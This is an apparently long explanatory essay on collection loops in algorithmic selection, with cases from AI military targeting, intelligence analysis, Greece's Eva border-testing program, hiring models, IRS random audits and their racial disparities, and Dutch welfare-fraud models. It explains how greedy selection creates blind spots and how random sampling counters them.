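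The best-known American targeting system is Maven, made by the software company Palantir. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The outdated intelligence would be a sign of a collection loop if the system's earlier output had led people to stop collecting new information about the building, but agencies also fail to update files for many other reasons. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

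Proposals to control such systems often focus on keeping a person involved, as a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require for AI targeting and control systems. A person can stop a bad strike, but a person already makes the decisions in the loops Stray describes. The requirement would help with data collection only if that person had information the system had not selected.

### Rating a sample of what the software selects

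Stray's main remedy is to give the recommender a measure of quality that doesn't depend on clicks. American agencies already have one, the IC Rating Scale, which reviewers use to judge whether a report meets the intelligence community's official standards for analysis. Reviewers would score a sample of what the software selects or writes, and developers could use the scores to compare two versions before releasing one.

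They could also train a second model to predict the scores and use its predictions to rank reports for everyone. YouTube and Facebook do something similar with user surveys. That way, a few hard-to-get ratings would also help analysts whose own lists nobody had checked.

Ratings need skilled people, and it is unclear whether agencies should use ordinary analysts or a special team. It is also unclear which rating scale would suit a recommender, and whether reviewers should score single reports or a whole day's selection. Reviewers have their own biases, so Stray expects ratings to make the software at best as unbiased as a careful analyst.

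Reviewers who see only what the software selects also can't tell what it left out. Suppose it selects 20 of 1,000 reports a day, and 20 of the other 980 are important. If reviewers read ten random unselected reports a day, they would find an important one about every five days. That is slow, but within a few months they would learn whether the software regularly missed one subject.

Even perfect ratings wouldn't reveal a bias in collection. Analysts reporting on the Iraqi depots could have cited every available picture and weighed each one carefully, and they would still have lacked a baseline from before March 2002.

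### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the *analysis of competing hypotheses* to stop analysts from settling too early on one explanation. Analysts list all the plausible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with each explanation, and then try to reject explanations instead of confirming a favourite. In a passage that Stray quotes, Heuer warns against rejecting an explanation merely because it is unproven, since analysts then stop looking for evidence that might support it.

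The evidence from Al Musayyib shows how the method can guide collection.

| Evidence | If Iraq was moving chemical weapons | If Iraq was moving ordinary ammunition |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker truck at the depot | Expected, to clean up leaks | Expected, to supply water or fight fires |
| Workers levelled the ground afterwards | Expected, to hide traces | Expected, to prevent fires |
| More trucks in pictures from spring 2002 | Expected | Expected, if satellites took more pictures |

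Each row fits both explanations, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer one over the other. More pictures of the same trucks would not have helped much. Pictures of depots that had never held chemical weapons would have been more useful, because any tanker trucks there would have shown that the trucks were a poor sign of chemical weapons.

Tests of the method have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people without experience as analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of the steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. It may also have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. Participants in both experiments received their evidence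 rather than choosing it, so the results don't show whether the method leads analysts to ask collectors for better evidence.

Stray expected in 2023 that analysts would soon be able to ask a system for evidence against their current view. The system could find neglected reports already in the files, but not satellite images that were never taken.

### Reserving some collection for unprompted search

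An agency can also set aside part of its collection for places that neither the software nor its analysts have selected. Suppose satellites can photograph 100 of a country's 1,000 military sites each day, and the software always selects the same 100. If the agency instead uses ten of those photographs for sites chosen at random from the other 900, each of the 900 will be photographed about once every three months on average.

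One picture a quarter reveals little about any single site, but the 900 pictures together would show how common tanker trucks are at ordinary sites. If the true figure were 10%, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points. An analyst who then saw a truck at a suspected weapons depot would know how unusual that would be at an ordinary site.

The agency would lose a tenth of the pictures that the software would have chosen, and during a crisis a commander may need them all. It could take the random pictures in quieter periods, when a missed picture matters less, and use the resulting baseline during a crisis. Random pictures also can't show what is inside a building, and the method doesn't work for human agents, who know only what their position lets them see. For agents, the nearest equivalent is to change the questions. American collectors could have asked Iraqi sources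 whether the weapons programmes still existed before asking how large they were.

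## Border testing in Greece: reserving tests for uncertain groups

In the summer of 2020, Greece reserved some of its COVID-19 tests for groups of travellers it knew little about, much as an agency could reserve some satellite pictures for unexamined sites. The country had reopened to tourists but could test only about one in six arriving households. From 6 August to 1 November, a program called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2021 by Eva's developers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes the system and its results.

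Other European governments based their travel rules almost entirely on each country's published cases, deaths or positivity rate (the share of tests that come back positive). Those figures depend partly on whom a country tests. Eva used test results from travellers who had recently arrived in Greece. This created a collection loop, because each day's results influenced which travellers were tested next. If the program had tested only the groups that seemed riskiest, it would soon have had no recent data on the others, a danger the developers called a "blind spot".

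### From travel form to test result

Eva worked in a daily cycle.

1. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region and one member's age and gender. In August and September, about 42,000 forms arrived a day.
2. The program sorted travellers into groups. It started with countries and, once a week, split off regions whose travellers tested positive notably more often. Age and gender never improved the predictions, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.
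3. It estimated the share of infected travellers in each group from the last 14 days of results, with a range of uncertainty.
4. It allocated the day's tests, about 5,300 on average, within the limits of each port.
5. The selected travellers gave a sample and isolated themselves for 24 to 48 hours while a laboratory processed it.
6. The results went into the next estimates.

The third step was difficult because only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive. A group's raw rate was so unreliable that assuming zero infections everywhere gave a smaller average error. The program therefore combined each group's results with the average for countries under the same travel rules:

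estimate = (a + positives) / (a + b + tests).

Here a/(a + b) is the average rate, and a + b is how many tests the average counts as. Suppose the average is 0.2% and counts as 400 tests, so a is 0.8 and b is 399.2. A group with 1 positive in 100 tests gets an estimate of 0.36% instead of 1%. A group with 100 positives in 10,000 tests gets 0.97%, because it has many more than 400 tests of its own. Statisticians call this method *empirical Bayes*.

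The program scored each group with the optimistic Gittins index, which rises with both the estimated rate and the uncertainty about it, and gave the next test to the group with the highest score. No results came back during the day, so without an adjustment the same group would have received test after test. The developers therefore counted each pending test as its expected result. For a group with an estimated rate of 1%, each pending test added 0.01 of a positive and 0.99 of a negative. This kept the estimate at 1% but reduced the uncertainty, which lowered the group's score until another group had the highest.

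The developers also made the program give its evidence less weight, typically 10% to 50% of its real strength. They adjusted this figure so that every group with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days. After an early surge, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a rule based on the estimates alone would not have picked. Most of these travellers came from groups with moderate infection rates, so the tests still found some infections. The average estimated rate among all tested travellers was about 20% lower than it would have been under that rule.

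### How following the best estimate fails

Suppose officials run 100 tests in each of two groups whose true infection rates are 1% and 2%. There is a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that they find no infections in the second group. If that happens and the first group has had one positive, the first group's estimate will stay above zero however many negatives follow, so a rule that always tests the group with the highest estimate will never test the second group again. It will find half as many infections as it would by testing the second group, even as its estimate for the first group approaches the true 1%.

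Empirical Bayes would not prevent this. With the average used above, the second group's estimate would be 0.16% instead of zero, and the first group's would almost certainly still be higher.

Computer scientists call such a rule *greedy*. The task is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the chosen one. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains when greedy rules fail. It defines a *decoy* as an account of the options that is right about the option it recommends but wrong about a better one. In this example, "The first group's rate is 1% and the second's is 0%" is a decoy. For problems with a finite number of possible accounts, the paper proves that if a decoy exists, a greedy rule that starts with one observation of each option has some chance of getting stuck forever,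 though the chance may be very small.

If no decoy exists, the greedy rule eventually learns to avoid the worse options. For example, if officials knew that the two groups' rates added up to 3%, then once they learned that the first was 1%, they would know that the second was 2% and test that group.

### Incomplete learning and self-confirming equilibrium

Someone who takes the value of learning into account can also stop experimenting too early. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who doesn't know how many customers would buy at each of several prices and learns only from the price charged. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand. The seller values profit today more than profit later, so after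 enough poor results at one price, the small chance that it is better may not be worth the cost of another trial.

Economists call this *incomplete learning*. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) extended the analysis to a wider range of problems and found that beliefs settle under general conditions, but not always on the truth. Stopping can therefore be the right choice for a seller who never finds out whether the other price was better.

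A short-sighted seller can get stuck more easily. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, one of two formulas gives a customer's chance of buying at price p, either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both give 50% at a price of 1. A seller who thinks the second formula is twice as likely as the first, and considers only the next sale, will charge exactly 1. Half the customers buy, as both formulas predict, so the seller never learns which is right. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, and charging the best price for the true formula would earn 7% to 9% more than charging 1. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who avoids such uninformative prices finds the right formula exponentially fast.

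Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a similar situation in games with several players. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others. These beliefs are right about everything that happens when the game is played, but they can be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. Suppose a baker stays out of a town because she thinks the existing bakery would start a price war. The bakery would actually have left its prices alone, but she never finds out. Officials who stop testing the second group of travellers similarly can't find out whether their beliefs about that group are wrong.

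### Optimism and random choice

One remedy is to rank groups by how high their rates could plausibly be, using the upper limit of a one-sided 95% range. If the first group has had 10 positives in 1,000 tests and the second has had none in 100, their upper limits are 1.7% and about 3%, so the rule tests the second group next. If about 75 more tests of that group are all negative, its limit falls below 1.7% and the rule returns to the first. Standard versions of this method, called *upper confidence bound* rules, slowly widen the range for a group that isn't being tested, so that it eventually gets more tests.

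Another remedy is to choose partly at random. In *Thompson sampling*, each group's share of tests equals the probability that it has the highest rate. Suppose officials know that the first group's rate is 1% and began by treating every possible rate for the second as equally likely. After 100 negative tests in the second group, there is still a 36% chance that its rate is above 1%, so it gets about 36% of the next tests. A simpler scheme reserves a fixed share of tests for people chosen entirely at random.

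Eva used optimistic scores to decide how many tests each group got at each port, then picked the travellers at random. The developers preferred these scores to Thompson sampling because the scores let them show officials the estimate and the uncertainty behind each allocation. Officials might otherwise have seen tests on groups with moderate estimates as wasteful.

### How many infected travellers Eva found

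Greece did not run another method alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting to estimate what other methods would have found. Suppose 10,000 travellers arrive from each of two countries, and Eva finds 20 infections in 4,000 tests of the first group and 2 in 1,000 tests of the second. Random testing with the same 5,000 tests would cover about 2,500 travellers from each country. It would find about 20 × 2,500/4,000 = 12.5 infections in the first group and 2 × 2,500/1,000 = 5 in the second, for a total of 17.5 compared with Eva's 22.

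This method was fairly reliable here because a random draw picked which travellers to test within each group, and border agents tested only 0.6% of arrivals on their own initiative. The researchers left those tests out. The table shows how many infected travellers each alternative would have found for every 100 that Eva found, with the same number of tests.

| Method | August and September | October |
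|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54 | 73 |
| More tests for countries with more cases per person | 69 | 92 |
| More tests for countries with more deaths per person | 73 | 89 |
| More tests for countries with higher positivity rates | 80 | 87 |

In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. Its advantage shrank in October because fewer people travelled and Greece could test 31% of them, up from 18%. The choice of whom to test matters less when a larger share of travellers can be tested. The researchers' cautious estimates of the standard errors range from 9 to 12 points, so Eva's October lead over the rules based on public figures could be due to chance.

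Public data predicted infection among travellers poorly. Models that used a country's cases, deaths and tests to predict whether more than 0.5% of its travellers were infected had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Adding the country's identity as an input raised this to 0.62. The researchers treated Eva's own estimates as the correct answers, so errors in those estimates may have made the public data look less predictive. But there are other reasons to expect public data to differ from infection rates among travellers. For example, German visitors to Greece were younger than Germans in general, and public case counts most often lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers.

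Eva still missed many infections. Testing 18% of travellers at random would find about 18% of those infected, so Eva, which found 1.85 times as many, found roughly a third. According to Fair Observer, Greece imposed a second lockdown in November after cases rose. The rise doesn't show how well Eva worked, because the virus also spread inside the country.

These comparisons also don't measure how much Eva's exploratory tests helped, because they don't include a greedy rule that learned from its own tests. Weighting can't easily supply that comparison, because a greedy rule would have collected different data in August, which would have changed its September estimates and the tests based on them. The results do show that choosing travellers by recent border tests worked better than choosing them at random.

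### Exploration in hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared a greedy model with an exploring one, using 88,666 job applications to a large American company between 2016 and 2019. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

Both models started from the same data on past interviews and estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The greedy model picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model added a bonus for applicants who differed from past interviewees, especially on traits that had varied little among them. Suppose 130 of 2,600 past interviewees had a theatre degree and the model used no other information. By Li and colleagues' formula, an applicant with a theatre degree would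 get a bonus of about 17 percentage points and anyone else about 1 point. If both had an estimated 10% chance, their scores would be 27% and 11%. The bonus for a theatre degree shrinks as the company interviews more people who have one.

| Who chose the applicants | Hired after an interview | Black or Hispanic share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Greedy model | 32% | 4.2% |
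| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The figures for the two models are estimates, because recruiters had not interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated those applicants' outcomes by weighting the outcomes of similar applicants whom recruiters did interview. Missing information is less of a problem for this method here than with bail judges, because recruiters had not met the applicants and saw little beyond the application details the models used. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. A third check used only applicants who had been interviewed. Of those the greedy model preferred and recruiters did not, 17% to 20% were hired, compared with 5% to 8% of those recruiters preferred and the model did not.

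The real data don't show a net benefit from exploration. Over the 16 months studied, the exploring model's estimated hiring rate was slightly below the greedy model's, and neither model visibly learned. One reason is that Li and colleagues could update the models only with interviews that had taken place. For example, if the exploring model chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn only from those five.

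In a simulation of how learning might work over time, Black applicants' chance of being hired after an interview rose to 100% over the period. Both models eventually adjusted to this change, but the exploring model did so much sooner because the greedy model seldom chose Black applicants. Such a large change is unrealistic, so the simulation is better evidence of which model learns faster than of how much a company would gain.

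The exploring model's bonus depended partly on race, ethnicity and gender, which could be unlawful in some places. Without that information, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. The label is also questionable, because a hire depends on the company's own managers. If they unfairly reject some interviewees, both models learn to predict those rejections. Performance ratings would have been a useful check, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had one.

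### Rare infections, changing rates and the people tested

Exploration is slow when the outcome is rare. Even 500 tests in a group with a 0.5% infection rate have an 8% chance of finding nothing. If a group's rate suddenly rose to 0.5% while it was getting only the minimum number of tests, about 36 a day, the first positive would take nearly six days on average to appear, plus up to two days for the laboratory to process the test.

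Infection rates changed quickly in 2020, so Eva discarded results more than 16 days old. The program had to keep exploring, because a group it stopped testing would be unknown again within about two weeks. The 16-day cutoff also limited the number of groups. At 5,300 tests a day, Greece had about 74,000 tests every two weeks, enough to give 148 groups the minimum of 500 with nothing left over for high-risk travellers. Visitors came from about 170 countries, although many sent too few people to need that many tests.

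Officials also changed the infection rates Eva was estimating. Over the summer, partly because of Eva's estimates, they put ten countries on a "grey list" and required travellers from those countries to show a negative test before arrival. A week later, infection rates among these travellers were an estimated 44% lower than they would have been otherwise, and arrivals were 39% lower. As with a health score that prompts extra care, the low rate doesn't show that dropping the requirement would be safe. The program could reduce one source of confusion by comparing grey-listed countries with each other, but it had no data on what would happen if the rule ended.

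Testing people in order to learn places a burden on them. Travellers selected for a test had to isolate for a day or two, and nearly all of them were uninfected. About 2,100 tests a day went to people whom a greedy rule would not have chosen. A traveller could be more likely to be tested simply because Greece had little recent data on the country they came from. Slivkins and colleagues note that people may consider such a burden unfair, since the benefits go mainly to those who come later. In hiring, by contrast, applicants chosen to provide new data gain an interview, while the company pays for it and another applicant may lose a place.

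## Tax audits: checking a random sample alongside targeted cases

The United States also audits some taxpayers purely to learn about the others, but keeps those audits separate from ordinary enforcement. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one in 190 individual tax returns. It selects most of them because it expects to find unpaid tax, and a small number at random.

### Two kinds of audit

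The targeted cases, called operational audits, usually cover a few items on a return, and many take place entirely by post. The National Research Program (NRP) instead draws a random sample, and its examiners check nearly every line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IRS carried out 780,627 operational audits of returns for 2014. The random sample had roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, or about 2% of all audits.

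The IRS sorts taxpayers into classes by income and by the credits they claim, then draws returns at random within each class. This lets it examine enough returns from a small class to learn something about it. Weighting the results later makes each class count in proportion to its share of the population.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two main ways the IRS uses the results of its random audits. The first is to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. The second is to train a selection model called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, which scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax bill significantly. Returns with high scores are more likely to be selected for an operational audit.

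DIF isn't trained on operational audits, so the audits it helps select don't affect its training data. Suppose DIF wrongly rated farmers as honest. Operational audits of farmers would become rare, but the random sample would still include farmers, and the next version of the model could correct the mistake. The drawback is that DIF learns nothing from about 98% of audits. In Henderson and colleagues' simulations, adding results from non-random audits improved the selection model.

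Random audits also miss evasion that examiners can't detect. Both studies note that NRP audits may miss evasion among people with the highest incomes. The IRS adjusts its estimates for undetected evasion, but these adjustments depend on assumptions that more random audits of the same kind couldn't test.

### Evasion that credit audits miss

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low and middle incomes, provides the clearest example of what targeted audits overlook. People can get too much of it by claiming a child who doesn't qualify or by underreporting their income. The IRS chose about three-quarters of its EITC audits for 2014 with a program designed to catch wrongly claimed credits.

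Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to estimate what other rules for selecting returns would have found. For EITC claimants in that sample, they knew the outcome of a full examination whether or not the return looked suspicious. They ranked these returns by different measures and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the IRS's actual audit rate for EITC claims.

Returns selected by the true amount of wrongly claimed credits understated tax by an average of $9,595, compared with $22,578 for those selected by total underreported tax. About 86% of the second group had underreported business income, compared with 27% of the first. Some people who underreported business income had high incomes but reported so little that they appeared to qualify for the credit.

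No real agency could rank returns by their true errors. Ranking them by a model's predictions instead gave averages of $5,952 for credit errors and $10,164 for total underreporting. An examiner who checks only whether a child lives with the taxpayer won't discover hidden business income, however many such audits the IRS runs. Examiners found that income in the random sample because they checked the rest of the return too.

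### Audit rates by race

The choice of what to predict also affects who faces an audit. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each filer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways.

The first method divides each person between the two groups by probability, so someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the difference, because it mixes people of different races whose names and neighbourhoods are similar. The second method fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability, from zero to one. It overstates the difference if people with a higher estimated probability face more audits for other reasons, such as lower income.

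The true difference lies between the two results under conditions that the researchers tested with race data from North Carolina voter records. For 2014, the difference was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Like the bounds on bail outcomes, this range doesn't require guessing the missing fact for each person.

Part of the gap arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audited claimants more often. But most of it arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. TIME reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of the audits concerning the credit. Elzayn and colleagues found that the disparity remained when they compared claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax.

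They then calculated audit rates by race for each of the simulated rules. The table uses the first of their two methods.

| How the IRS picks EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
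| Largest true underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Black claimants were more likely to claim a child who didn't meet the rules, possibly in part because those rules fit unmarried couples badly. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

The target doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap was wider in practice than it would have been if taxpayers were ranked perfectly by credit errors. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that prediction errors contributed. For instance, the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child qualifies, and the father's name was missing more often from the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers.

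The IRS had decided to look for credit errors, and even a model that predicted them perfectly would have picked Black claimants more often, so a collection loop is not the main explanation. But the IRS couldn't have used the targeted audits to find out what it missed by focusing on those errors.

Selecting returns by predicted underreporting instead of predicted credit errors would make audits more expensive. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return has substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. The switch would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93%, and the average cost from about $33 to $345. The average amount detected would rise by about $4,200, far more than the extra cost, but the IRS would need more trained examiners or have to do fewer audits.

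### How the IRS responded

The Journal of Accountancy reported in May 2023 that the IRS had said its initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel (2023) wrote to Congress that internal work had validated the general findings. He promised to substantially cut postal audits of the EITC and some other credits in the 2024 fiscal year. The IRS had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways of selecting cases.

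According to a subcommittee's advisory letter on the Treasury Department's website (2024), the IRS had also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from the incoming stream and begun picking the most productive cases as they arrived. It did so because people who claim the EITC early in the tax season differ from those who claim it late. These steps should reduce the disparity, but they fall short of the full change of target that Elzayn and colleagues simulated.

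### Combining revenue and measurement

Since random audits find less unpaid tax, Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure unpaid tax across the population. They treated the NRP returns from 2006 to 2014 as if they were all the returns in the country. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. It received the results a year late, as the IRS often does, so the first two years' choices were random.

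They developed a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling, which works like this:

1. A model predicts how much underreported tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The algorithm groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It draws a bin at random, with better chances for bins with higher predictions, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
4. It uses inverse-probability weighting to estimate the average for everyone.

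One setting controls how strongly the draw favours high predictions. Every bin has some chance of being selected, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong. The table compares this method with others. "Bias" is how far the average estimate was from the true value, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs, both as a percentage of the true value.

| Method | Tax found over nine years | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
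|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy: highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with a random share, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy with a random share, estimate from that share only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
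| Adaptive bins, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The greedy method found the most tax, so following the model did not leave it stuck with a bad choice. Henderson and colleagues think this may be because the pool changed every year and the model's errors led it to select varied returns. They warn that this may not be enough exploration in a larger population. The method did harm the estimate of the tax gap, which was off by about a sixth.

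Adaptive bins removed nearly all the bias while giving up only 5% to 7% of the revenue. But an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one run. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 19% for the greedy method, 25% to 31% for adaptive bins, and 10% for the greedy method with a random share and an estimate from the model. The argument for adaptive bins is that their errors tend to cancel out over many years, while a bias repeats and can't be measured without random data. Federal guidelines from 2018 also called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments.

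A more precise estimate requires more random audits. By the square-root rule, raising the sample from 600 to 15,000 returns, about the size of the real NRP, would cut the spread of the purely random estimate from 15% to about 3%.

Methods that found more tax also audited more people with high incomes. An optimistic method, loosely similar to the one used at the Greek border, audited even more high earners than the greedy method but didn't find more tax. Its predictions for high earners were very uncertain, possibly because their tax bills vary a lot, and extra audits don't remove that kind of uncertainty.

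### The price of 500 random audits

Suppose an agency can do 10,000 audits a year. Targeted audits find a violation 40% of the time, and 10% of all taxpayers have one. If every audit is targeted, the agency finds 4,000 violations. If it moves 500 audits to random selection, it finds 3,800 with the targeted audits and about 50 with the random ones. That is about 150 fewer violations, a drop of just under 4%.

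In return, the agency learns the general rate to within about 2.6 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500) = 0.026.

The loss would be smaller if the agency gave up its least promising targeted audits, which probably succeed less than 40% of the time. The agency would find as many violations as before if the random results helped it select the other 9,500 audits better, raising their success rate from 40% to 41.6%. But a line-by-line audit takes longer than a narrow one, so 500 of them would displace more than 500 ordinary audits.

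Measuring rare violations takes much larger samples. Estimating a 10% rate to within a fifth of its value, between 8% and 12%, takes about 860 random audits. For a violation on one return in 1,000, the same relative precision takes about 96,000. A random sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing no such case.

A random sample may also include too few members of a small group to estimate how often they break the rules. If a group makes up 2% of taxpayers, a random sample of 500 includes about ten of its members. Even if 10% of the group break the rules, there is a 35% chance that none of those ten do. A random sample would need about 25,000 audits to include 500 members of the group. The agency could instead reserve 250 audits for the group and estimate its rate of rule-breaking to within about 3.7 percentage points. But the estimate for everyone else would be less precise, and the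 agency could not do this for every small group at once.

### Compliant taxpayers and a smaller IRS

The main objection to random audits is that they burden people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues cite critics who also say that random audits ignore known areas of evasion. An audit that finds nothing can seem unfair and may make the person audited less willing to comply later. In the example above, moving 500 audits to random selection means auditing 150 more people who followed the rules.

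Targeted audits also burden compliant people. Over a third of the greedy method's audits in the simulation found less than $200. Random audits spread the burden widely, and an average taxpayer has about a one in 10,000 chance of being selected in a given year, while a biased model can burden the same group every year. That is a reasonable defence of a small random sample, but the people selected still have to document every line of a return. Their burden gives the IRS a reason to keep the sample no larger than its estimates require.

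The number of NRP audits was already falling before the recent cuts, according to Henderson and colleagues. The IRS had then lost 31% of its revenue agents, who perform audits, by March 2025 (CFO Brew, 2026) and 19% of its total staff by October 2025 (Tax Policy Center, 2026). It opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024 (Reuters, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Audit revenue fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year (The Fiscal Times, *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts*, 2026). The agency's budget fell to $11.2 billion for 2026, and the White House has proposed $9.8 billion for 2027 (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Hits Trump Administration Chopping Block—Again*, 2026).

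These figures don't separate random audits from the rest, so they don't show whether the NRP has shrunk in proportion. Federal law on improper payments effectively requires some random audits of EITC returns, but other parts of the sample may be easier to cut. A smaller agency needs just as many random audits for the same precision, because precision depends on their number and hardly at all on their share of the total. If the agency in the example could do only 7,000 audits, it would still need 500 random ones to learn the general rate to within 2.6 points. Those would be 7% of its work instead of 5%, which would make them more tempting to cut when managers are short of revenue.

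### Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam also had a random sample, but the city mixed it with other cases to train its model. From 2017 to 2021, the model scored about 30,000 welfare recipients using 315 facts about each, and officials investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model and its training data for *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The data came from past investigations, which had begun with anonymous tips, campaigns against particular groups, random selection or the model's own scores. The city retrained the model every year.

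About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those whom the city had picked at random. Mixing cases from different sources can create false patterns even if every investigator is fair. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, and investigators find a violation in 60% of cases that began with a tip and 30% of those that began with a campaign. If 80% of the women in the data came from tips and 80% of the men from campaigns, 54% of the women and 36% of the men would have a recorded violation. A model trained without data on how each case began would rate women as riskier.

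The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same total size would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, and being young raised a person's score. If young people's scores were too high, investigating more of them could eventually have corrected the error, but would have subjected them to checks that could include home visits.

The city's own tests found that the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. Braun and colleagues found that the model gave higher scores to parents, women and people with poor Dutch. They couldn't test whether those scores were wrong, because the city withheld the outcomes and didn't identify which cases it had picked at random. The random cases would have made the fairest test, because neither tips nor earlier scores had influenced their selection.

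In 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that using low literacy as a stand-in for another characteristic could bias the results, and that the city had taken too few precautions. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Rotterdam accepted all six recommendations and suspended the model that year.

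Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. It left out age, gender and nationality, but it was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reviewed the model and found that over half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

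The city investigated anyone with a score above 0.56. If half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applicants did, a score of 0.56 would correspond to about a 9% chance that an applicant deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports concluded that this cut-off was probably too low.

In a first test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training cases by nationality until the difference almost disappeared. This evened out the model's mistakes but, unlike the weighting used for patrol counts, did not make past investigations representative of all applicants. In a pilot with real applications in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also led to more investigations without finding errors in applications much more often,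 and the city shelved it that November.

Lighthouse Reports describes no random sample in Amsterdam. In the first test, investigators rechecked applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for applicants. The city could have rechecked a random set of unflagged applications on the same terms, which would have revealed some of the model's misses. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* explains that during the pilot, staff could still refer an application that the model had not flagged. That depended on someone becoming suspicious.
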